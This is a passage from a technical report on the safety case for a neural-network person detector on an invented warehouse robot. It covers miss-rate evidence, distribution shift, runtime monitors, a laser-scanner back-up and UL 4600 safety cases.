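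*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on the ExamAI project's workshops, sets out the traditional view that such limits do not apply to software, because safety standards count all software faults as systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the usual alternative, in which developers apply more rigorous techniques as the SIL rises. The aviation software standard DO-178C warns that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes this warning but concludes that AI designers still need a rough idea of the order of magnitude they have to reach.

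Braband (Siemens Mobility) and Schäbe (TÜV Rheinland) go further in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that many machine learning models are statistical models, so part of the budget for dangerous random failures should cover their errors. The calculation for the invented robot divides the budget this way.

The traditional view relies on a disciplined development process, but a detector has no written specification for that process to start from. The ExamAI report considers tables of AI-specific measures for each SIL, but notes that safety standards define no metric for how effective a measure is. If the builder also leaves out the failure rate, there is very little evidence that the detector is good enough for PL d.

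However, the same hourly failure rate carries a different risk for a detector, because its failures can happen together. Relays wear out one at a time, so a fleet of 50 robots rarely has two relay failures on the same day. If the company issues a new uniform that the detector cannot recognise, all 50 robots fail that morning. A rate averaged over many years does not show that the failures happened at once, so meeting the hourly limit is necessary for the hypothetical robot but does not replace the search for whole groups of scenes that the detector misses.

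### Frames and encounters

Counting frames overstates the evidence when many of them come from the same encounter. If a camera takes ten frames per second and a worker is in view for five seconds, each encounter supplies 50 frames, and the builder reaches 30 million frames after 600,000 encounters. But 600,000 encounters without a miss only show that the miss rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times the limit.

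The shortcut of treating misses as independent can also make a small test look sufficient in a braking calculation. The invented robot hits a worker only if the detector misses him in seven consecutive frames. If the detector misses one frame in ten and the misses are independent, the chance of seven in a row is 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷, so a few thousand frames would seem to be enough evidence for PL d. Miss rates of this size are realistic for older detectors. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) lists detectors from 2018 to 2021 that miss about 9 to 11 percent of mostly visible pedestrians in a set of street images, averaged over several false-alarm settings, and about 47 to 53 percent of heavily hidden ones.

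The calculation fails if some workers are hard to see throughout the encounter. Suppose one worker in a hundred is kneeling behind a pallet and the detector misses him in every frame. The miss rate per encounter is then at least 1 percent, which is 100,000 times the limit, even though the average miss rate per frame can still be one in ten.

The independence assumption also appears in formal reliability models. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) measures reliability as the probability of an error on a random input, which treats successive inputs as independent. This assumption suits separate photographs better than video.

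Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, show how much the choice of unit can matter. They trained a small network to find people in thermal images from drones. When frames from the same recordings appeared in both the training and test data, the network found 32.7 percent of the people. When they held out whole recordings, it found 12.3 percent, with slightly more false alarms. They call this comparison exploratory, partly because they had inferred the recordings from frame numbers. In a repackaged version of another public data set, they found that 66 of 103 test images were exact copies of training images. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole recordings or locations instead of single frames.

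Even encounters are not fully independent. In a warehouse with 30 workers, 30 million encounters average a million per worker, which is strong evidence about those 30 but much weaker evidence about a new colleague. If the detector reliably detects all 30, and they are a random sample of possible workers, it could still regularly miss up to 9.5 percent of possible workers, at 95 percent confidence. The builder should therefore report the number of people, sites and days alongside the number of encounters.

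### A small untested condition

All these calculations assume that the test data resemble the scenes in the warehouse. If 1 percent of encounters take place in a condition that the test data left out, and the detector misses 1 percent of the people there, those encounters alone raise the overall miss rate to at least 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the limit. Thirty million test encounters without a miss would not have revealed this. To stay within the limit at a miss rate of 1 percent, the untested condition could make up at most one encounter in 100,000, or roughly one a year for each robot.

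*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula, 2026) comes from a company whose robots move among crews installing solar panels. Kneeling, squatting or deeply bent workers make up 0.95 percent of the examples in the company's curated images. The paper also tests a detector on 200 rendered construction scenes, with the same human models standing and in poses from the paper's collection. The share of people the detector found was about 17 percentage points lower for the collected poses than for standing. Smaller boxes do not fully explain this, since most of the gap remained after matching the figures' heights. The detector found only 54.6 percent of the standing figures after training on 200 construction images, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of a finished product's miss rate.

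A builder can express the required similarity as a number. Let B be the largest factor by which any scene is more frequent in use than in the test data. Then

P(M) in use ≤ B × P(M) in the test.

If no scene is more than ten times as frequent in the warehouse as in the test (B = 10), the builder needs to show a miss rate below 10⁻⁸ in the test, which takes 300 million encounters without a miss. If the test data left out a scene that occurs in the warehouse, B is infinite and the test sets no limit on the warehouse miss rate. Premise 4 of the distribution-shift objection can therefore be stated precisely as the claim that somebody has to supply B from a source other than the test results.

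### Data drift and concept drift

TR 5469 divides changes after training into two kinds. Data drift is another name for distribution shift, and in the warehouse it happens when:

- workers put on winter coats,
- an electrician replaces the lamps with ones of a different colour, or
- a technician fits a new camera model.

An image of a person in a coat still shows a person, so the correct label for each image stays the same, but the detector now gets more images that it handles badly.

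Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, the original training labels may have counted a person sitting on a forklift as part of the vehicle. If the operator later decides that robots must stop for forklift drivers too, the same image needs a different answer.

TR 5469's definition of concept drift is confusing because it says that a change in the input distribution accompanies the drift. Its example is a better guide. A network judges the minimum safe distance from an operator, and when someone increases the machine's speed, the required distance grows "despite both process and inputs having stayed the same".

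The invented robot has the same weakness. If the operator raises its speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, it travels 0.6 metres before braking and 2 metres while braking, a total of 2.6 metres. The stopping zone is 2.5 metres, so the robot hits a worker standing still at its edge even if the detector reports him at once. Every test result for encounters at that distance is then out of date, even though the images are the same.

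The two kinds of drift need different responses. After a change in speed, the builder can rescore the recorded encounters with the new braking distance, but a change in clothing requires new images. A change in speed often requires new images too. If the builder enlarges the zone to 3.5 metres to allow for the higher speed, the detector has to find workers who appear smaller than those in the original test.

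Retraining is the usual remedy for both, but it creates a new detector, so the builder cannot simply carry over the 30 million encounters that the old version passed. TR 5469 calls software updates a significant undertaking in functional safety and recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design. An operator also has to notice drift before anyone can correct it, and this requires monitoring the detector in operation.

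### A detector in a new place

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, measured what happens when a person detector moves. They recorded street and road scenes around Grenoble in France, trained copies of the same detector, YOLOv8n, on several public data sets, and tested each copy on the others. The table gives average precision on colour images, where 1 is perfect:

| Training images | Tested on the same data set | Tested on Grenoble |
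|---|---|---|
| M3FD (Dalian, China) | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| FLIR ADAS | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| FLIR Aligned | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Grenoble | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The score of the detector trained in Dalian drops from 0.77 to 0.22 for two reasons. The Grenoble images are harder, since even a detector trained there reaches only 0.51. The remaining gap between 0.51 and 0.22 comes from training on Dalian images instead of Grenoble images. Testing on a different dataset does not always lower the score this much. The detector trained in Grenoble scored 0.52 on FLIR ADAS, about the same as on the Grenoble images.

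Labelling differences can also cause part of such a gap. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) warns that data sets name and divide objects differently, so a reasonable detection can be scored as an error. This matters less for the class "person", but data sets also differ in the minimum size at which annotators box a person.

The figures come from roads, and conditions vary less in a warehouse. Average precision combines missed people and false alarms, so nobody can convert 0.22 into a miss rate for a protective stop. The size of the change is still a warning to a builder who tests a robot in one warehouse and sells it to another.

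The confidence threshold τ may not transfer either. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold of a standard detector, YOLO11n, on images from one location to give 0.5 false alarms per image. At new locations the detector raised 0.87 per image, and in an earlier run with the same method, false alarms were more than three times the targets. They measured false alarms, but the threshold also affects how many people the detector misses. A builder who fixes τ at the factory should therefore measure misses again at each site.

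### Reweighting by operational profile

An operational profile states how often each condition occurs in use. If the test data have the right conditions in the wrong proportions, the builder can correct the result. Let qᵢ be the share of encounters that take place in condition i, and mᵢ the miss rate there. Then

P(M) = Σ qᵢ · mᵢ.

This also lets the builder test rare dangerous conditions more often than they occur, as clause 10.2.5 recommends for unlikely events with a high impact. The weights then restore the real proportions.

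Suppose the invented detector missed nobody in the following test, where nᵢ is the number of independent encounters in each condition:

| Condition | Share in use (qᵢ) | Test encounters (nᵢ) | 3 × qᵢ / nᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 0.989 | 10,000,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dim light | 0.010 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Dim light and dusty lens | 0.001 | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

With no misses in any condition, the 95 percent limit on the overall miss rate is the largest value in the last column, 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. This value comes from the most ordinary condition and is three times too high. To bring every row down to 10⁻⁷, the builder needs at least 30 million × qᵢ encounters in each condition, which is again 30 million in total. Reweighting corrects the proportions of the conditions without reducing the number of encounters needed.

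It is more useful when the proportions change. If dim light rises from 1 to 30 percent of encounters in winter, the second row becomes 9 × 10⁻⁷, and the builder can see without new tests that the evidence is three times weaker. The National Academies propose that benchmark data sets for safety-critical machine learning cover a range of such distributions, with the risk below the tolerable level for each. A warehouse builder could do the same with summer, winter and peak-season profiles.

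The method has three conditions:

- **Every condition in use must appear in the test.** A condition that the test omits could have a miss rate of 100 percent, so it adds its entire share to the limit.
- **The scenes within a condition must be typical.** If all the tested workers in dim light stood upright, the weights cannot correct for those who kneel.
- **The profile must be right.** An operator who records for three months with one robot collects about 21,900 encounters. A condition that never appears among them could still make up 1.4 encounters in 10,000. With a miss rate of 1 percent, this would contribute 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, or 14 times the limit.

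The recordings can also distort the profile. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this happened to their figure of 0.95 percent, because their software kept only people whose body joints it could estimate with confidence. Four checks suggested that people in low poses passed this filter about 0.3 to 0.7 times as often as others. If the true factor is one half, low poses made up nearly 2 percent of the people before filtering. The checks may mislabel poses, so the researchers recommend inspecting a sample of the rejected examples by hand. The builder of the invented robot should do the same before calculating any weights.

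### Combining robustness with usage

Reweighting uses sampling to estimate every miss rate. Zhao and colleagues also use evidence about robustness. They criticise ordinary test-set accuracy because a test set rarely represents real use, covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs and does not measure how small changes to an input affect the result.

Their starting point is the probability λ that a classifier gets a random input from the operational profile wrong. If the builder divides the possible inputs into small regions that each have a single correct answer, their definitions give

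λ = Σ Op(region) × (1 − R(region)).

Op(region) is the probability that the next input falls into the region, and R(region) is the probability that the classifier then gives the correct answer. The tester can estimate R by sampling perturbed inputs or prove that it equals 1.

Proofs could greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the hypothetical builder had proved that the robot stops correctly in regions containing 99.99 percent of all encounters. The remaining 0.01 percent could have a miss rate of up to 10⁻³ without pushing the overall rate above the limit of 10⁻⁷. Showing that they meet this rate takes 3,000 such encounters without a miss, instead of 30 million. But only one encounter in 10,000 would fall outside the proven regions, so waiting for 3,000 of them would again take 30 million encounters. The builder would have to stage them and justify that the staged scenes represent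 the real ones.

For camera images, 99.99 percent is far from achievable, because a region of barely visible changes around one frame rarely contains even the next frame. Regions defined by a few physical quantities, such as lamp brightness, are larger, but the builder then has to show that real scenes differ from the recorded ones only in those quantities.

The model also requires each region to have one correct answer. Zhao and colleagues support this with an earlier finding that, in several image data sets, pictures with different labels lie well apart. Half the smallest distance between such pictures was usually three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. The builder needs a probability for every region, which is hard to estimate for images with more than a million values. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the model on a simulated underwater vehicle. Because the model is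 for classifiers, a detector would first need a definition of the correct answer for each region, such as "stop" or "drive on".

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In an example from the National Academies, a classifier returns several possible labels for a photograph of a fox squirrel, with a guarantee that the set includes the correct label 99 percent of the time.

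The builder of the invented robot could use it for the bottom edge of the box, from which the robot estimates a worker's distance:

1. Collect 999 independent encounters that the developers did not use for training, and mark the position of the worker's feet in one frame from each.
2. Record how many pixels too high the detector placed the bottom edge in each frame.
3. Sort the errors and take the tenth largest. Suppose it is 24 pixels.
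4. In operation, move every bottom edge down by 24 pixels.

If the next encounter comes from the same mix of scenes as the first 999, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it is one of the ten largest is 1 percent, so the corrected edge is at or below the worker's feet at least 99 percent of the time. This holds for any detector, though a poor one needs a larger correction. With a correction of 24 pixels, the robot treats a worker who seems to be 2.7 metres away as being 2.5 metres away, so it stops a little too early for most people.

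The guarantee is an average over all encounters. If kneeling workers make up 1 percent of them, the correction could fail for every kneeling worker and still meet the 99 percent guarantee.

It also covers only workers who have a box. The builder can apply the same procedure to the confidence threshold by setting τ to the tenth-lowest score among the 999 workers. But if the detector produces no usable box for ten or more of them, the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one at which the robot never moves.

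For a limit of 10⁻⁷, the procedure needs at least 9,999,999 encounters, since it cannot guarantee a rate that low with fewer. This is a third of the 30 million in the earlier calculation because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the samples the builder might have collected and gives no 95 percent confidence about the one actually collected.

The guarantee depends on the same assumption as clause 10.2.5. If some scenes are up to B times as frequent in use as in the sample, an error rate of 1 percent can grow to B percent. The National Academies therefore say that developers must calibrate measures of uncertainty to the conditions after deployment. This can be fairly easy for simple measures when the correct answer soon becomes known, as it does when a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds. Similarly, when the warehouse robot detects a worker 2 metres away,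 software could look back at the frames from 5 metres and count how often the detector missed him there. But if the detector never reports the worker, the software has nothing to trace back, so the recalibration leaves out the encounters in which the protective stop fails.

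## Monitoring the detector and limiting its failures in operation

A builder who cannot show that the detector misses fewer than one person in ten million can still arrange the robot so that a miss rarely ends in a collision. Clause 10 of TR 5469 covers such arrangements. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an architecture that tolerates a failure is preferable to improving the AI alone. The clause lists three options: a back-up function that uses no AI, a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits, and redundant AI components whose outputs the system combines. According to a note, one of them is sufficient. This is too lenient for the invented robot, because some options reduce the evidence the builder needs far more than others.

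### A back-up without AI

The obvious back-up is a safety laser scanner, which sweeps an infrared beam across a horizontal plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Scanners rated for PL d are commercially available. The builder connects the scanner's stop signal to the brakes, so the robot stops for any object within about 1.8 metres, regardless of the network's output.

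TR 5469 describes a monitor that detects when the AI's output may be unsafe and switches to the back-up. The scanner runs all the time and needs no switch, so nobody has to show that a monitor would detect a missed person.

If everyone in the robot's path crosses the scanner's plane, the scanner provides the protective stop and the detector drops to usage level C. The builder then does not have to prove a miss rate for the detector, but still has to show that the detector cannot interfere with the scanner, for example by muting it or delaying its signal on a shared computer.

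Some people do not cross the plane. A worker may sit on a stack of pallets with his feet up, or lean into the aisle from a ladder. Suppose this happens in one encounter in 10,000. For these encounters the detector is still the only protection, and if it may use the whole permitted rate, its miss rate there must stay below

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³.

The builder can support this with 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, instead of 30 million.

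Bloomfield and Rushby use nuclear power as a model for making such a guard act less often. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when operation drifts towards the edge of the safe range, and a separate shutdown system guarantees safety. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer. At usage level C, the detector has the role of the limitation system, and the scanner that of the shutdown system.

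### Supervising the speed

A supervision function, or safety cage, limits what the rest of the system may do. On the robot it could be a short piece of conventional software between the navigation and the motors. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot can stop within a free distance d if its speed v satisfies

0.3·v + v²/2 ≤ d.

The supervisor limits speed to 1.96 metres per second with 2.5 metres free, 1.15 with 1 metre free, and 0.74 with half a metre free. The formula accounts for inertia, which matters under TR 5469 because a moving system can become unable to avoid a forbidden state before it reaches it. Control engineers call this kind of limit a barrier function.

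If the scanner measures d, the supervisor is as reliable as the scanner. But if d comes from the detector and the detector misses a worker, the supervisor treats the aisle as empty and allows full speed.

The supervisor can also work without information about people, for instance by capping the speed at 0.5 metres per second in aisles where pickers walk. The robot then stops in 27.5 centimetres and can miss a worker at the edge of the 2.5-metre zone in 44 consecutive frames, instead of six, before it is too late to stop. This helps a great deal if the detector misses the worker intermittently, but not at all if it never reports the worker. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can inhibit an AI component until it behaves like the limiter, and a robot that drives slowly everywhere gains little from a person detector.

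### Two detectors instead of one

For redundancy, the builder adds a second person detector and stops the robot if either one reports somebody. If each misses 3 people in 10,000 and the misses are independent, the pair misses

(3 × 10⁻⁴)² = 9 × 10⁻⁸,

which is just below the limit. Each detector would need only 10,000 test encounters without a miss.

Multiplying the two detectors' miss rates is valid only if their misses are independent. If the second detector also misses one in ten of the encounters the first one misses, the pair's miss rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 300 times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, but call the multiplication naive, because nobody has a feasible way to validate independence and some scenes are hard for every detector. Testing the pair as a unit avoids assuming independence but again takes 30 million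 encounters.

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, and lists different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors as sources of diversity. For the robot, a different sensor is likely to help most. Two camera networks from different teams both receive a dark image when a lamp fails, and earlier tests showed that clothes designed against one detector often hide the wearer from others. A thermal camera needs no lamps, and printed colour patterns have little effect on it, though a warm machine or a thick coat may affect it. The clause also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures, but a simulation covers only the causes programmed into it.

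### What a runtime monitor can watch

A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs, outputs or internal state during operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong.

Input monitors check the image or the conditions in which the camera takes it. A light meter on the robot can detect that the light in an aisle has fallen below 20 lux, the lower limit of the domain, and a printed chart at the charging station can reveal a dirty lens. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call this operational design domain monitoring and distinguish it from out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring, which rejects inputs unlike the training data. Simple limits rarely work for OOD monitoring of camera images. For example, an image of a kneeling worker taken in good light through a clean lens passes both checks, even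 if the training data contained nobody kneeling.

TR 5469 names four points to settle when developing a monitor. For the light meter they might read:

- **Fault:** the detector misses people in light it was not trained for.
- **Sign at runtime:** the meter reads less than 20 lux.
- **Benchmark:** how often the meter reads more than 20 lux in an aisle that is darker.
- **Intervention:** the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second and reports the aisle to maintenance.

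Output monitors check the detector's reported boxes for plausibility. A person who was 4 metres away a moment ago cannot have vanished, so a tracker can keep their position for a while after the detector loses them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses then lead to a crash with a stopped car. A tracker on the robot that keeps each person's position for one second would bridge ten missed frames, but it would not help with a worker the detector never found.

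Confidence scores may not reveal a missed person, because the detector may not have drawn a box to score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried using the highest score in each frame to predict missed road users and found it worse than guessing. They think this is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top score.

Internal-state monitors use a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between the image and the bounding boxes. Many try to detect what Dario and colleagues call out-of-model-scope inputs, meaning those on which the network fails, even if they look ordinary. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring, which looks for unfamiliar images, gives only a rough indication of errors because a model can handle unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones.

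### How well monitors work

Three recent studies of monitors for object detectors measured different things:

| Study | What the monitor should flag | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* | Boxes around kinds of object that were not in the training classes | 56 to 86% flagged, depending on the data sets | 5% of boxes around known objects |
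| Yatbaz and colleagues | Frames in which a laser-based detector missed a road user | 80% flagged | 50% of the other frames |
| Same | Same | 95% flagged | 76% of the other frames |
| Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* | Images in which a camera-based detector missed a person | Share of people found in accepted images rises from 64.3 to 84.5% | 5% of images without a miss |

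Lee and colleagues' method detects unknown objects better than the other methods in their comparison that use no outside model, as measured by a score averaged over all alarm thresholds. A basic method that relies on the detector's own confidence flags only 19 to 28 percent of the unknown objects in the same tests. However, Lee and colleagues' method only scores boxes that the detector has already drawn, so it can reveal that a "person" is really a mannequin but can't find a worker the detector missed.

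The study also shows that an overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of boxes. With one threshold for all boxes in a set of driving images, the rate ranged from almost zero to 36.6 percent, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. When the researchers compared each box only with similar ones, the rates ranged only from 2.6 to 5.8 percent. A builder who checks only the overall rate could end up with a monitor that raises false alarms for a third of the workers who are half out of view.

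Yatbaz and colleagues addressed the harder problem of missed objects. Their monitor reads activations over several frames and was tested on 6,019 frames of street scenes, 15 percent of which contained a miss in the corridor ahead of the car. It outperformed the same monitor run on single frames. But when set to detect 99 percent of the frames with a miss, every version raised false alarms on more than 90 percent of the frames without one.

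The study by Zimmermann and colleagues comes closest to the warehouse problem. They trained a network to compare the activations of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and to reject images in which YOLOv8 had probably missed someone. Established out-of-distribution (OOD) scores hardly helped. YOLOv8 found 65.1 to 65.5 percent of the people in the images accepted using these scores, which suggests that most of the misses were in photographs that looked normal.

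Their monitor cut the share of people missed in accepted images by 57 percent on photographs like those it was trained on, but by only 16 percent in rain, snow and fog. Even on the familiar kind of photograph, YOLOv8 missed 15.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Those photographs include many small and hidden people, so the figure does not predict the miss rate in a warehouse, but it is far above one in ten million.

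### What a false alarm costs

At ten frames per second, the robot processes 36,000 frames an hour. A monitor that raised false alarms on 5 percent of them would stop it 1,800 times an hour, or once every two seconds on average.

If a needless stop takes 20 seconds, including the return to speed, and the operator accepts losing 1 percent of running time, the limit is 36 seconds an hour, or fewer than two stops. The false-alarm rate would then have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame, a thousand times lower than in the studies by Lee and by Zimmermann and colleagues.

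The builder can make the monitor wait for three alarms in a row before stopping the robot. If alarms in successive frames were independent, this would leave about four or five stops an hour, but a scene that triggers one alarm usually triggers the next. Waiting also uses part of the 0.6 seconds in which the robot can still stop in time.

Besides losing time, a stationary robot blocks the aisle for the trucks behind it, and staff who have to restart it several times a shift will look for a way to switch the monitor off. Slowing the robot to 0.3 metres per second is less disruptive. At that speed it needs only 13.5 centimetres to stop, so it can keep moving until the alarm clears. Without a scanner, though, the area would still count as an operating hazard zone under ISO 3691-4.

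### Evidence for the monitor itself

If the detector has a miss rate p and the monitor catches a share c of the misses in time, the rate that remains is

p × (1 − c).

If the detector misses one person in 10,000 (p = 10⁻⁴), the monitor must catch 99.9 percent of the misses to reach 10⁻⁷. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the builder needs about 3,000 independent misses, all caught by the monitor. Collecting that many misses takes about 30 million encounters. Showing 10⁻⁷ without a monitor would take about the same number, so the monitor saves no testing.

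Developers can provoke misses with staged scenes, but they then have to argue that these resemble the misses that occur in use. That argument is manageable for a light meter, because an engineer can explain why it fails. A monitor that is itself a neural network also lacks a written specification, and the same two objections apply to it. Because it stops the robot automatically, it is also at usage level A1, like the detector.

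Under TR 5469, the builder of an AI-based monitor has to justify how independent it is from the primary system. That is difficult for a network that receives the same image through the same lens, since glare that hides a worker from the detector may also keep the monitor from flagging the miss. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks and acknowledge that a pattern designed against both YOLOv8 and DINO could go unnoticed. The false-alarm rate also depends on the site, because the bound that Lee and colleagues derive holds if the reference boxes and the boxes encountered in use come from the same distribution. Distribution shift can therefore make the monitor less reliable along with the detector.

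A learned monitor can still be useful as an extra layer that finds some of the detector's misses and collects images for retraining. The builder should not allow the detector a higher miss rate on the strength of the monitor without measuring how many misses the monitor finds.

### What the documents ask after release

All four documents extend the work beyond delivery, with different emphases:

- **TR 5469, clause 9.5,** treats incident statistics from operation as continuing evidence of safety. Developers add reported incidents to the test scenarios.
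- **ISO/IEC 24029-2, clause 7.5,** covers robustness in operation. A builder could follow it by repeating proofs and perturbation tests on frames recorded at the site.
- **ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14,** makes safety monitoring in operation mandatory for road vehicles, according to Ricardo Camacho of the test-tool company Parasoft, writing in All About Industries in December 2025. It includes collecting field data, detecting anomalies and controlling over-the-air updates.
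- **UL 4600** uses safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has support and somebody has to act.

An SPI for missed people needs data from a source other than the detector, and the laser scanner can supply it. Whenever the scanner stops the robot, software saves the preceding frames and a reviewer checks whether the detector had reported anyone.

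Suppose the builder claims a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ for a detector backed up by a scanner. A fleet of 50 robots meets about 360,000 people in a month of continuous running, so the builder should expect 3.6 misses. If the claim is true, nine or more misses occur in only about 1 percent of months, so nine is a reasonable threshold for doubting it. For a claim of 10⁻⁷, the expected number is 0.036, so a single confirmed miss is reason to doubt the claim.

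A month with no misses among 360,000 encounters is much weaker evidence, because the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of a miss is still 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 83 times too high for PL d. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. Strong prior confidence in the design can extend the forecast to about ten times the observed period, but that confidence comes from conventional assurance, which a neural network lacks. A year without a collision therefore gives about even odds of another, which is a poor reason to remove the scanner.

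Slower indicators can give earlier warning. The builder might track the average brightness and colour of images of an empty aisle, the rate of needless stops, and the number of detections with scores just above τ.

### New lamps in the warehouse

Over one weekend, the company that runs the invented warehouse replaces its fluorescent tubes with LED lamps, without changing the robot. The new light is whiter, shadows fall in different places, and some lamps flicker at a rate that leaves faint bands in the camera image.

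| Evidence | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Stands after a review | People kneel and fall as before, but reviewers should look for new glare on the floor |
| Stopping distances | Stand | Brakes do not depend on light |
| Rating of the laser scanner | Stands within the maker's limit for ambient light | The scanner supplies its own light |
| Proofs for recorded frames | Still true, but of little use | The frames no longer represent the site |
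| Severity ranges for perturbation tests | Lapse | The tester measured them under the old lamps |
| Miss rate | Lapses, except where daylight dominates | The detector now receives different images |
| Confidence threshold, 24-pixel box correction, alarm thresholds | Lapse | The builder set them on images from the old lamps |
| Patch tests that the detector passed | Lapse | Printed colours look different to the camera |
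| Patches that beat the detector | Assume that they still do | Nothing suggests that the new light is safer |

The builder can limit the damage by asking the electricians to replace the lamps one aisle at a time. A technician photographs a dummy in the same position under the old and the new lamps, in 3,000 scenes. If the detector never misses a dummy under the new lamps that it found under the old ones, then with 95 percent confidence the new lamps cause such a miss in fewer than one in 1,000 scenes of this kind. This test would expose a serious problem within days, but its bound is 10,000 times looser than the limit for a robot that relies on its detector alone. Such a robot would need 30 million encounters under the new lamps, or some other protection in the meantime.

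The robots can start work on Monday morning with the scanner fitted. The operator keeps ladders and raised seating out of the robots' aisles until the builder has repeated the 3,000 staged encounters with people outside the scanner's plane.

The builder also has to be told when the lamps are changed. Maintenance staff have no reason to think of lighting as part of a robot's safety equipment, so the operating instructions should list it. The brightness indicator will show a change that nobody reported.

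A new camera causes the same losses and also introduces an error in distance estimates if the software keeps the old focal length. For example, the replacement may have a focal length of 600 pixels while the software still assumes 800. The feet of a worker 2 metres away then appear 300 pixels below the horizon, and the robot calculates his distance as 2.7 metres. Because that is outside the stopping zone, the robot drives on even though the detector found him.

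Retraining changes the network but not the site. The hazard analysis, attribute table, test images and scanner's rating still hold, but every result obtained with the old weights lapses, including the proofs, the patch tests and the thresholds of any monitor that reads activations. TR 5469 calls for regression validation after such iterations, which means checking that the new version still does what the old one did. The overall miss rate can hide regressions. If the new network finds 40 kneeling workers that the old one missed but misses five standing workers that the old one found, the miss rate improves, but developers should look at the images of those five workers first.

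## Building and judging the safety case

The safety case is the document that sets out what each proof, perturbation test and staged encounter shows about the robot, and why the results together justify letting it drive among people. The results are not enough to justify that decision without this explanation.

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety company Edge Case Research, explain the three parts of a safety case as questions: what "safe" means (claims), why the builder believes the product is safe (arguments), and where the data are (evidence). For the invented robot, one claim might be that the detector reports people lying in a dim aisle, with 400 test images as the evidence. In the argument, the builder then has to explain why those images resemble the real aisles at night. If a test report has no argument, readers have to guess why.

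### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600 sets criteria for judging a safety case and leaves the design process to the builder. Each clause states a requirement, then lists prompt elements, which are topics for the builder to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* cites lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road as examples from the first edition. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, told the magazine that builders only have to address the prompts relevant to their product.

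The scope of UL 4600's third edition (UL, 2023) requires builders who exclude a condition from the ODD to show that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. If a builder excludes snow, the safety case still has to cover unforecast snow. If the vehicle might stop in its lane, for example, the builder has to argue, with evidence, that snow is rare enough at the site for such stops to be acceptable. The same duty applies to the warehouse's lower limit of 20 lux. The case has to cover both the light meter that detects a darker aisle and the accidents that robots might cause by stopping there.

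The safety case also has to identify what people contribute to safety, but UL 4600 doesn't cover methods for making sure they do it. The builder of the invented robot therefore has to record in the case that electricians report new lamps, and look elsewhere for a way to make sure they do.

According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 sets no performance criteria, pass/fail criteria or acceptable risk level. It considers a product safe if the remaining overall risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that whoever writes the case therefore decides what "safe" means. It also notes that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole product, so that a builder cannot justify many small risks whose total is too large. For the invented robot, PL d supplies the missing risk level, and UL allows a case to rely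 on other functional safety standards.

An independent assessor has to review the case. Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the assessor may work for the builder and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team judge the technical substance. An assessor could therefore confirm that a case contains a patch test without judging the quality of the patch.

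### Perception and machine learning in UL 4600

Clause 8 of UL 4600 follows the path from sensors to actuators. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska apply clause 8.4 to every perception component and also apply clause 8.5 to those that use machine learning.

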